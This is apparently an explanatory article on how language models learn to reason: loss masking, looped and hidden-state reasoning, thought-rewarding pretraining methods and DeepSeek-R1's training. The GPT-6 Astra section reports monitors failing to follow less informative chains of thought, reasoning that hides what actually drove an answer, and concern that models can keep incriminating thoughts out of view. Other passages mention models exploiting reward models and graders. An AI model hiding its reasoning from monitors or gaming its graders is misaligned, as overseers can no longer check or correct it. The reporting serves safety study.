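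Suppose the current model gives the 12 after "3 × 4 =" a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.9. The losses are 2.3 and 0.1, so the excess is 2.2 and the token is worth learning. For a comma that could just as easily have been a full stop, the two models might give 0.05 and 0.06. Both losses are high, but the excess is only 0.2, because the reference model can't predict the comma either. A token that both models find easy also has an excess near zero.

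Compared with ordinary training on the same web pages, this raised average accuracy on nine mathematics tasks from 21.6% to 38.1% for the smaller model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the larger one. On a general mixture of text and code, the gain averaged 6.8 points on 15 benchmarks.

However, the mathematical reference model had learned from 500 million tokens of curated mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, and the ordinary model got no benefit from that text. Without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3 points, so the curated text probably contributed a good deal. Rho-1 also still uses a second model to assess every token and decide which ones count towards the loss. Some methods for training a model on its own rollouts select tokens in a similar way.

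A 2025 experiment, however, seems to favor scoring every token. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on questions and answers, once with a loss on every token and once with a loss only on the answer. In the PrOntoQA task, each example gives a series of facts and asks a true-or-false question that takes several steps to settle. Scoring only the answer led to faster progress at first, but accuracy stalled at around 80%, while scoring every token eventually gave 100%. On simpler questions about things that had not come up in training, scoring only the answer gave about 70% and scoring every token nearly 100%.

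Lin, Zhang and Xu argue that predicting the other tokens adds noise, which keeps the model from memorizing answers. They support this with an artificial task in which a model learns to shift numbers by pairs of operations, surrounded by random tokens. One operation subtracts 2 and another subtracts 8, but the training data wrongly shows the pair subtracting 6 instead of 10. When training scored every token, the model was more likely to learn the separate operations correctly and treat the mislabeled pair as an exception. Random tokens have no content to learn, so this result suggests that noise can help.

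In PrOntoQA, though, the other tokens are structured sentences, and predicting them may also teach the model to read the facts. The researchers also trained a model first on everything except the answers and then only on the answers. It reached 100% as well, which fits both explanations.

The two experiments are compatible. Rho-1 began with a pretrained model and still scored most of the text, dropping only tokens the model had little left to learn from. The answer-only GPT-2 had no pretraining and was scored on only one token per example. When Lin, Zhang and Xu used a pretrained GPT-2 instead, it learned PrOntoQA much faster with answer-only training than with all-token training, and they recommend answer-only training for fine-tuning. But PrOntoQA's examples contain no written solution steps, so the recommendation doesn't extend to masking such steps.

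## Reasoning in hidden states

A loss mask excludes reasoning tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text. Some designs use no reasoning tokens. The model carries out the intermediate steps in its hidden states and writes only the answer, so those steps produce no tokens for a per-token loss to score.

### Feeding a vector back in

In ordinary generation, the software draws a token, and that token's own vector enters the bottom layer at the next position. Continuous thought skips the drawing. For "What is 3 × 4 + 5?", it works like this:

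1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the hidden reasoning.
2. The top layer's vector at the marker goes straight into the bottom layer as the next input, in place of a token.
3. The model runs all its layers on that vector, and the new top-layer vector becomes the input after that.
4. After a set number of rounds, such as six, the software inserts a closing marker and the model writes 17.

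Each round carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. With six rounds, a 60-layer model can do a chain of about 420 dependent calculations instead of 60. The vector can also hold far more information than a token, which holds about 17 bits. But Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that the extra capacity may fill with noise, or with patterns unrelated to anything the model learned from language.

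### Running the same layers again

A looped model instead adds depth before each token. Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. Text passes through the model's 22 layers, and the resulting vectors then pass through the same layers again. The model produces probabilities for the next token only after the second pass.

The model runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers and saves memory because it stores the parameters of only 22. The second pass still takes as much computation as 22 new layers would. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training less stable.

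Other developers' models loop more. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. A 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 has four looped layers between two opening and two closing ones. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose the number. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers.

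A looped model can still write an ordinary chain of thought, and it still learns from a loss on every token of its training text. Looping only adds computation between scored tokens.

### What the loss can reach

Suppose a model gives the token 12 a probability of 0.6, samples it, and later has to predict 17. To improve the choice of 12, training would need to measure how a tiny change in the parameters affects the loss on 17 through that choice. But raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.601 almost always leaves the sampled token the same, so the choice provides no gradient. The loss on 17 can still adjust the computation at earlier positions through attention, but its gradient can't pass through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train these choices.

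A chain of vectors has no draw in it. A tiny change in the first vector slightly changes the second, and so on up to the probability of 17. For three hidden vectors, and leaving aside the shortcuts through attention, the effect of the first on the loss is a product:

∂loss/∂h₁ = ∂loss/∂h₃ × ∂h₃/∂h₂ × ∂h₂/∂h₁

This calculation, called backpropagation through time, is much older than transformers. Its weakness is that the product of many factors tends to shrink or explode. Ten factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient about a thousandfold, while ten factors of 1.5 multiply it by about 58.

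Whether to take another hidden step also remains a yes-or-no choice. Developers either fix the number of steps in advance or train the model to output a probability of stopping, as in the Universal Transformer, an early looped design from 2018.

### Hidden steps trained on the answer alone

If the loss on the answer can reach every hidden step, it might be enough to teach the model to reason. Chen and colleagues tested this on an enlarged version of GSM8K with about 386,000 training problems. They compared a model that learned to answer immediately, one that ran six hidden steps first with a loss only on the answer, and one that learned from written steps. They repeated the comparison with a larger model and on PrOntoQA's logic questions.

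| Test | Answer only | Hidden steps, loss on the answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 18.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 33.0% | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 78.6% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The hidden steps made almost no difference. In GPT-2, most of the gradient went to the first hidden vector and little to the other five, whereas in backpropagation through time the earliest steps usually get the least. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, relying on the first vector and barely using the others.

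They then tried a staged method from earlier work by Hao and colleagues, which replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time:

- Stage 1: [vector] 12 + 5 = 17
- Stage 2: [vector] [vector] 17

The loss covers all the text that is still written out. In stage 1, the model has to predict the 12 that begins the second step, so the vector has to encode the product of 3 and 4. Training this way raised GPT-2's accuracy to 31.2%. Adding hidden steps on the same gradual schedule but without the written steps gave at most 18.7%, so the gain came from the written steps rather than the schedule.

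Chen and colleagues also trained a second network to reconstruct each written step from its hidden vector. Combined with the staged method, this raised accuracy to 34.9%, or 39.1% with two vectors per step. Without the staged method, accuracy was only 18.2%. Each vector still had a training target, but the model apparently did not use the vectors' content when it answered. Scoring each hidden step helped only when the model also had to use that step to predict the next one.

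On PrOntoQA, the staged method reached 97.4%, compared with 80.8% for written steps. Hidden reasoning can outperform written reasoning on some tasks, but here it first had to learn from written steps. This fits the theorems on parity, since answers alone lack information about the intermediate steps and extra depth doesn't supply it.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that accuracy is strictly limited by how much of the written reasoning can be recovered from the vectors. But in one version of their experiment, they forced each vector to resemble the average of its step's token vectors. This made the steps harder to recover than in any other version, yet accuracy was 23.2%, higher than when they trained on the answer's loss alone. The experiments used small models and no reinforcement learning, so they don't settle what a much larger model could discover for itself.

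### Where recurrence works

Other forms of recurrence have done much better. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters. At each token, the upper part of the network receives the final vector from the previous token along with the new token. Despite the name, the design doesn't repeat its layers before each token. The table gives accuracy on sequences longer than those in training, for the best of five ways of dividing the eight layers.

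| Task | Ordinary transformer | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 256 bits | 50.1% | 100% |
| Order of five items after 256 swaps | 0.9% | 97.3% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, expressions of length 63 | 33.2% | 93.4% |

The parity models had trained on at most 40 bits and the swap models on 32 operations. Removing the feedback reduced accuracy on both tasks to chance on long sequences. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens kept accuracy at 99% on 64-bit parity but lowered accuracy after 64 swaps from 100% to 20%.

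These tasks suit hidden steps unusually well. At each step, the model reads one new symbol and applies the same simple rule. The parity training also included strings of only 3 bits, which make the rule easier to find. In a school arithmetic problem, the steps vary, and the model has to work out which ones it needs.

Feedback between tokens also slows training. An ordinary transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, but a model with this feedback has to process them in order. In one timing test, training ran more than four times as fast without the feedback.

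Looped models avoid most of this cost because they repeat layers at each token without waiting for the previous one. Raschka describes several results that favour them:

- In the 2025 model with a variable number of loops, scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, but school arithmetic and programming benefited from more.
- In another 2025 study, looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved multi-step mathematics.
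- A September 2026 study called SMELT matched looped and ordinary models for size and computation per token, and estimated that looping needs 6.8–18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

The results from looped models in these studies don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues. The looped models learn from ordinary text, where a scored token follows every few passes through the layers, so training never has to teach a long chain of hidden steps from a single answer. Their success is evidence that extra depth works when combined with per-token scoring, but not that hidden reasoning works without that scoring.

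### GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used looping and that this made its reasoning harder to see. Shortly after the release, Raschka wrote that the looping was highly likely, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

Raschka quotes a response to the reporting from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This would fit a model that runs its layers twice but also, as Raschka points out, one with twice as many ordinary layers. If the figure is right, Astra isn't doing long hidden reasoning before each token. But the figure compares Astra with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

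Astra still writes a chain of thought, but OpenAI has published evidence that it has become less informative. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. This monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. When Astra and Sol both worked at medium effort, the monitor did worse with Astra on almost every test.

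OpenAI attributes most of the fall to shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on two tests. In those tests, a change the researchers made to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI considers only part of this a real improvement.

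Two other measurements point to why the chain of thought may be less revealing:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their form or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Time horizon on mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The instructions included using only lowercase letters and avoiding certain words. A model that can follow them may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The time horizons come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that Astra's time horizon may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

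Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers are concerned that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, feared that developers would scale up the hidden reasoning until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. The cause of Astra's shift toward hidden reasoning is disputed.

OpenAI's researchers share the fear but deny that it applies to Astra. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki and the alignment researcher Tomek Korbak co-wrote, calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said a move to architectures that reason in hidden states was probably the most worrying threat to that opportunity. But according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor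 How AI Thinks*, he attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes".

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for the decline, and looping is not one of them. First, models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, some of which developers have to supervise. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

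Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame, because more capable models generally need fewer tokens. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but Raschka doesn't think the difference makes Sol much harder to interpret.

The published evidence doesn't rule out looping. In the system card, OpenAI is confident that architecture didn't cause the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought, but that claim doesn't cover monitorability as a whole. OpenAI also found that this control rises with the ability to reason silently, which the extra depth from looping should increase. The clearest test would be to train two models that differ only in looping and compare their chains of thought.

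The closest experiment Raschka describes is the Full-bandwidth Transformer (August 2026), which passes vectors from one token to the next. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The researchers didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would also have shortened the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

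### Training on good examples without a grader

One argument, from July 2026, is that hidden reasoning could help with alignment even though people can't read it. The argument starts with tasks that no program can check, such as inventing a joke. For these tasks, developers usually collect human ratings, train a reward model to imitate them, and use it to grade the language model's rollouts. The language model may then learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of writing better jokes.

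Supervised fine-tuning on good jokes needs no grader, but the jokes rarely come with the thinking behind them. If the model reasons in vectors before it answers, developers can compute the usual per-token loss on a good joke and backpropagate it through all the hidden steps. People supply good answers and don't judge the model's own, so training doesn't reward the model for deceiving a judge.

Critics replied that being trainable by gradients doesn't make a model better aligned. Developers could pursue the same objective with a written chain of thought, using the probability the model gives to the good answer as the reward in reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning would then be safer only if following the gradient directly led to better-behaved models than sampling does, and the original argument included no reason to expect that.

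The proponent answered that the sampling method would probably need more data, so in practice developers would fall back on reward models. The case therefore depends on efficiency, which researchers can measure. The proponent also accepted that agents, which act over many steps in an environment, would still need reinforcement learning.

The recipe also has difficulty with open-ended tasks. A request for a joke has thousands of good answers, but the training example contains only one. If hidden reasoning settles on a different good joke and improves it, the loss will usually rise because the example becomes less likely. Training therefore favours reasoning that keeps many possible jokes under consideration, even though this is a poor way to write a joke.

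Chen and colleagues used a very similar method, training hidden steps on the answer alone. The steps gave almost no benefit, even in arithmetic, where each problem has a single right answer.

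## Thoughts rewarded for predicting the text that follows

Ordinary text can supply the reward for a model's written thoughts. The model reads part of a web page, writes some reasoning and then predicts what comes next on the page. Training makes the thought more likely if it helped the prediction and less likely if it didn't. No one writes a target for the thought or grades it. If this works on a large scale, then during pretraining a model could fill in the thinking that published text leaves out.

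### A thought after every token

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended STaR, which keeps the reasoning that leads to right answers, from sets of questions to arbitrary text. Their method has three steps:

1. **Think.** The model writes a short thought after every token of the text, between two special markers. The software generates all the thoughts in parallel. Each pass through the network adds one token to every thought, and each thought can read only itself and the text before it.
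2. **Mix.** The model predicts the next token with the thought and without it, and a small extra network sets the weight of each prediction. Thoughts make predictions worse at first, so the model needs a way to discount them.
3. **Learn.** The reward is the log-probability of the next several true tokens, minus the average for all the thoughts sampled at that position.

Looking ahead several tokens makes the reward depend less on the exact next word and more on the content that follows. After "3 × 4 =", a thought that works out the whole sum helps predict the later 17 as well as the 12. The software scores these later tokens with teacher forcing. The text also keeps its ordinary per-token loss, so only the thoughts have no target.

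Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without any training on those tasks. Training on general web text raised the scores to only 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts helped more, but in several runs accuracy fell later in training.

Thoughts barely improved predictions for most tokens. After "the person is run-", the ending "ing" is nearly certain with or without a thought. Thoughts helped mainly with hard tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. On a page about magnesium nitride, the model recalled part of the reaction's equation in one thought, which helped it predict that the procedure begins by heating the metal. Other thoughts were little more than guesses at the next few words.

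Generating a thought at every token is also slow. In *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that Mistral took 11 times as long to produce its first token with 8-token thoughts, and 26 times as long with 16-token thoughts. They shortened the thoughts in stages and finally trained the model to predict without them. This version ran at the original speed and averaged 41.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts and 32.0% for the original model. With Qwen2.5 7B, it kept only part of the gain, averaging 54.4%, compared with 57.5% for Quiet-STaR and 48.7% for the original model. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require thoughts at answer time, but some of it may come from additional training on mathematics, which the original models didn't receive.

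### A reward for the right token

In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a long chain of thought and then makes a prediction, which earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the text and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. To skip easy tokens, the researchers used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain and trained only on those.

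Training started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Before training, the model was much less accurate when it reasoned before predicting. On the hardest tokens, it was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time with reasoning. On a broader set of uncertain tokens, its accuracy with reasoning reached 45.1%, compared with 41.6% for direct prediction. This roughly matched direct prediction by a 32-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model had to generate a whole chain of thought for each token.

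*LoopRPT* (2026) also found that telling a small Qwen3 model to think made its next-token predictions much worse. The paper applies reinforcement pre-training to Ouro, ByteDance's looped model, so that the extra computation happens in the loops. After this training, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro needed an average of 2.28 loops per token instead of 3.51, and its GSM8K score rose from 81.8% to 85.4%.

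A reward of 0 or 1 works badly when several continuations are equally good. A model can't work out by thinking whether an author wrote a comma or a full stop after "3 × 4 = 12". If all eight attempts choose the full stop and the text has a comma, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The reward also encourages the model to guess at phrasing. In one of Dong and colleagues' sample thoughts, the model lists words that commonly follow "we can go over some", such as "examples", "steps" and "methods".

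Still, the training improved accuracy on other tasks, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. On 200 problems with checkable answers, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, whereas ordinary next-token training on the same text cut it to 10.7%. This drop looks like the collapse that Twist and colleagues found when they fine-tuned reasoning models on text without reasoning blocks, so it is probably better evidence that the training text was unsuitable than that the thoughts were valuable.

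### A reward for the gain in probability

RLP, from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and several universities, replaces the 0 or 1 with a measure of how much the thought helped:

reward = ln(probability of the true token with the thought) − ln(its probability without the thought)

The second probability comes from a copy of the model that predicts the text without generating thoughts. After every update, the software moves the copy's parameters 0.1% of the way towards the current model's, so the copy lags slightly behind.

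Suppose the copy gives 12 a probability of 0.2 after "3 × 4 =", and a thought raises it to 0.5:

reward = ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

This reward equals the fall in the per-token loss, from 1.61 to 0.69. A thought that only restates the context and leaves the probability at 0.2 gets no reward, and one that lowers it to 0.1 gets a reward of −0.69. If the token is easy and the copy already gives it a probability of 0.98, even a perfect thought gets only 0.02.

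The comparison with the copy has less influence on training than it seems to. RLP samples several thoughts at the same position and computes each one's advantage by subtracting their average reward from its own. The copy's prediction is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. If two thoughts lower the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.05, their rewards are −0.69 and −1.39. Both are worse than not thinking, but the first is above average, so training makes it more likely. RLP therefore ranks thoughts against one another, as Quiet-STaR does. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the lagging copy with making training more stable, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

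In this stage, they applied no per-token loss to the text and updated the model only through its thoughts. They rewarded just one random token per document. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, rewarding one token can require generating about 33,000. Rewarding every token of a billion-token collection could therefore require generating 33 trillion, more than the 20 trillion used to pretrain the larger of their two main models. Shortening the thoughts to 64 tokens lowered a small model's benchmark average to 11.5%, compared with 42.2% at a limit of 2,048. Doubling the limit to 4,096 made almost no difference.

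The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science after RLP on a billion tokens of general pretraining text, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text and 30.3% before either kind of training. In a separate test, RLP on 170 million tokens of reasoning-focused text gave 43.4%. Ordinary training gave 35.0% on the same amount of text and 38.0% on 6 billion tokens, which took as much computation as RLP. With ordinary web pages, RLP still reached 42.1%.

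RLP also outscored Reinforcement Pre-Training on this model, 42.9% to 35.7%, with equal computation. On larger models, RLP raised the average for NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron from 42.8% to 61.3% and for Qwen3-14B from 60.7% to 65.0%.

The equal-compute test shows that the gains don't come from computation alone. But RLP trains the model to reason before it predicts, while ordinary training on web pages doesn't. So some of the improvement may come from the model learning to use reasoning abilities it already had, something later training would teach it anyway.

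### Hiding the context from the predictor

If a model can read the context when it predicts, its thought doesn't need to contain much. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate, frozen judge model that reads only the thought and predicts the next word. The reward is the probability the judge gives to the true next word. For "I like fruits a lot, so for lunch, I ate two", the thought might say that the next word names a fairly large fruit, and the judge then gives "pears" a probability of 0.2.

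This makes restating the context more useful, since copying the sentence into the thought passes it to the judge. The researchers' example thought copies the sentence before reasoning about the fruit. They also penalize thoughts that move the judge's probabilities too far from those it would give after reading the context directly. The penalty is meant to stop the model from naming a few favourite words instead of reasoning about what would fit.

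Shen and colleagues trained models on about 45,000 words from 178 short mystery stories, selecting words that GPT-4.1 mini judged to need reasoning. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than before on seven of ten benchmarks and lower on three. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on five, lower on four and the same on one. Most of the changes were small. Ordinary training on the selected words lowered performance much more, cutting Llama's score on MMLU, another broad exam, from 72.9% to 39.3%.

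### Predicting passages by their meaning

The reward depends less on exact wording if the model predicts a whole sentence and a second model judges whether its meaning is right. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this reward at the Chinese company Tencent in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. They also had the model fill in missing sentences using the text on both sides. The judge reads the prediction but not the thought. The reward was too strict at first because a prediction could run past the end of the target sentence, so they let the judge compare it with several following sentences.

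After a short stage of instruction training, this method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose only from 45.5% to 47.5%. The training text included curated mathematics questions and answers as well as web pages.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (January 2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tried a similar reward in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training on tasks. They first had a 120-billion-parameter model insert thoughts into web and mathematics text. A smaller model then trained on the result with an ordinary loss on both the text and the thoughts. Next, it wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and earned a reward of 1 when a judge found the continuation close enough to the original. The table gives Llama-3-8B's average on five benchmarks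 before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with checked answers.

| Mid-training | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with scored thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Scored thoughts, then rewarded thoughts | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Most of the final improvement came from training Llama on thoughts scored token by token, which added 18 points over training on ordinary text. Rewarding Llama's own thoughts added less than 4 more. However, the scored thoughts came from a much larger model, so the 18 points include whatever Llama learned from that larger model.

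Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned well, gained little. The average of its five scores fell from 59.0% before mid-training to 42.9% after training on the inserted thoughts, then rose to 59.5% after training with rewarded thoughts.

### How much of the gain remains

A lead matters only if it remains after the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checked answers. The table gives the lead over the comparison model in percentage points.

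| Experiment | Measure | Lead before later training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 200 problems | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7 billion | Benchmark average | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 12 billion | Benchmark average | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 2024 competition exam | 6.6 | 2.3 |

The lead remained after later training every time, but it usually shrank a lot. In Tan and colleagues' work, the lead of rewarded thoughts over scored thoughts alone also fell, from 11.7 points to 3.6. For the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron, one of the science averages after the later training was two points lower with RLP than without it. This supports the suspicion that the methods partly teach early what later training would teach anyway.

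None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gains would last in models as large as the leading ones. Dong and colleagues fitted a smooth curve showing that next-token accuracy rises with training compute, but they fitted its three adjustable parameters to six points from a single model.

Reinforcement learning with checked answers provides indirect evidence. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied it to unfinished models and found that it worked after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining, although some early runs failed. A model with 4 billion parameters gained no more than one with 1 billion, but adding mathematical text to the pretraining data increased the gain considerably.

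### Rewards from a reference answer

The same kind of reward works on questions that come with a reference answer, even when no one can write a program to check the model's answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFree, a method that keeps the model's reasoning but replaces its answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability the model gives to the reference answer after that reasoning.

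Suppose that after its reasoning, the model gives the correct answer, 17, a probability of 0.7. A checker would give a reward of 1 in 70% of rollouts and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time, which is the same on average and less noisy. The averages match only if there is one correct way to write the answer. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the model usually writes 1.6, VeriFree's reward is low.

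VeriFree also trains the model to produce the reference answer, with a weight equal to the same probability. JEPO, an earlier method, uses a weight of 1 regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six, JEPO still trains the model to write "six" after it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to disconnect its answers from its reasoning.

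Qwen3 models trained with VeriFree on 61,000 questions, each with an answer of fewer than seven tokens, scored 46.9% on MMLU-Pro with 1.7 billion parameters, 63.5% with 4 billion and 67.2% with 8 billion. Training with a separate model as the checker instead gave 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%.

Long answers are harder to reward by their probability. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so every thought gets almost no reward. Using the log-probability avoids this problem, because a thought that raises each token's probability to 0.51 raises the log-probability by about 2, which is easily enough to learn from.

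*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. On MATH problems with short answers, Llama with greedy decoding scored 42.7% when trained with checked answers, 44.2% with the probability as the reward and 43.3% with the log-probability. When answers were sampled instead, the log-probability version fell to 34.7%, while the other two stayed above 41%. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes severely, so the model learns to spread its probability over several answers.

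On long mathematical proofs, the probability reward taught Llama almost nothing, as expected. With the log-probability reward, the model learned to stop thinking, and its thoughts shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about 5 of which were formatting. It predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a model fine-tuned without thoughts (both had a perplexity of 3.04). When Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalized short thoughts, the thoughts stayed long but performance got worse. They also fine-tuned the model on the proofs with its thoughts in the context but excluded from the loss. This kept the thoughts from collapsing, but the model only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

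They suggest that thoughts hurt prediction at first because pretraining taught the model to predict text without them, so training favours the shortest ones. A long proof may also contain enough tokens for the model to reason internally as it writes. The test measured how well the model predicted one particular proof, not whether it could write a correct one, so it could have missed useful thinking.

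A more selective reward might help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most across rollouts. In a proof, these would tend to be those that depend on the reasoning. More training might help too. JEPO's developers trained for about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did, and their model eventually did better on long answers than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

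## Rewarding only the final answer

When a program can check the answer, it can supply the reward in place of a web page or a reference solution. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model trained this way, R1-Zero, could learn to write long working without any worked examples after pretraining. Its successor, R1, was more readable. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both models, and a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls R1 "quite influential".

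### A full training step

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Each training step had four parts:

1. **Prompts.** The software took 32 questions and put each into a template that told the model to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own tags.
2. **Rollouts.** The model wrote 16 responses to each question, 512 in all. A response could run to 32,768 tokens.
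3. **Check.** A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct result earned an accuracy reward, and properly placed tags earned a format reward of equal weight.
4. **Update.** GRPO turned the 16 rewards for each question into advantages, and the training program raised or lowered the probabilities of the tokens accordingly.

Suppose two of the 16 responses to "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" answer 17, and all 16 use the tags correctly. The format reward is the same for every response, so it cancels out. Each token in the two correct responses gets a weight of +2.65, and each token in the other 14 gets −0.38.

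To save time, the software generated 8,192 responses at once and used them for 16 steps. By the sixteenth step, the model was learning from responses that a slightly older copy of itself had written. Clipping guards against this mismatch by limiting how far a token's probability can move from its value in the older copy. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek let that probability rise elevenfold, because tighter limits cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

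R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million responses. It went through its training questions 1.6 times, which implies there were roughly 208,000 of them.

### Why R1-Zero skipped human solutions

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They argue that a model that imitates people's solutions can't discover better ways of reasoning that people don't use. The longer paper adds that written solutions often omit the reflection and checking that went into them.

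DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network to grade either the answers or the steps in reasoning tasks. Its researchers had found that models learn to exploit such graders during long training runs, and retraining the grader takes a lot of computation.

Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%.

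Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" appeared rarely early in training, occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after step 8,000.

Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning to the model's own adaptation, and the developers didn't set a target length. But both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had penalized the longest reasoning.

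R1-Zero also isn't an example of reasoning without token-by-token scoring, because its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text with an ordinary per-token loss. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that training on this text helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

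### What readable reasoning cost

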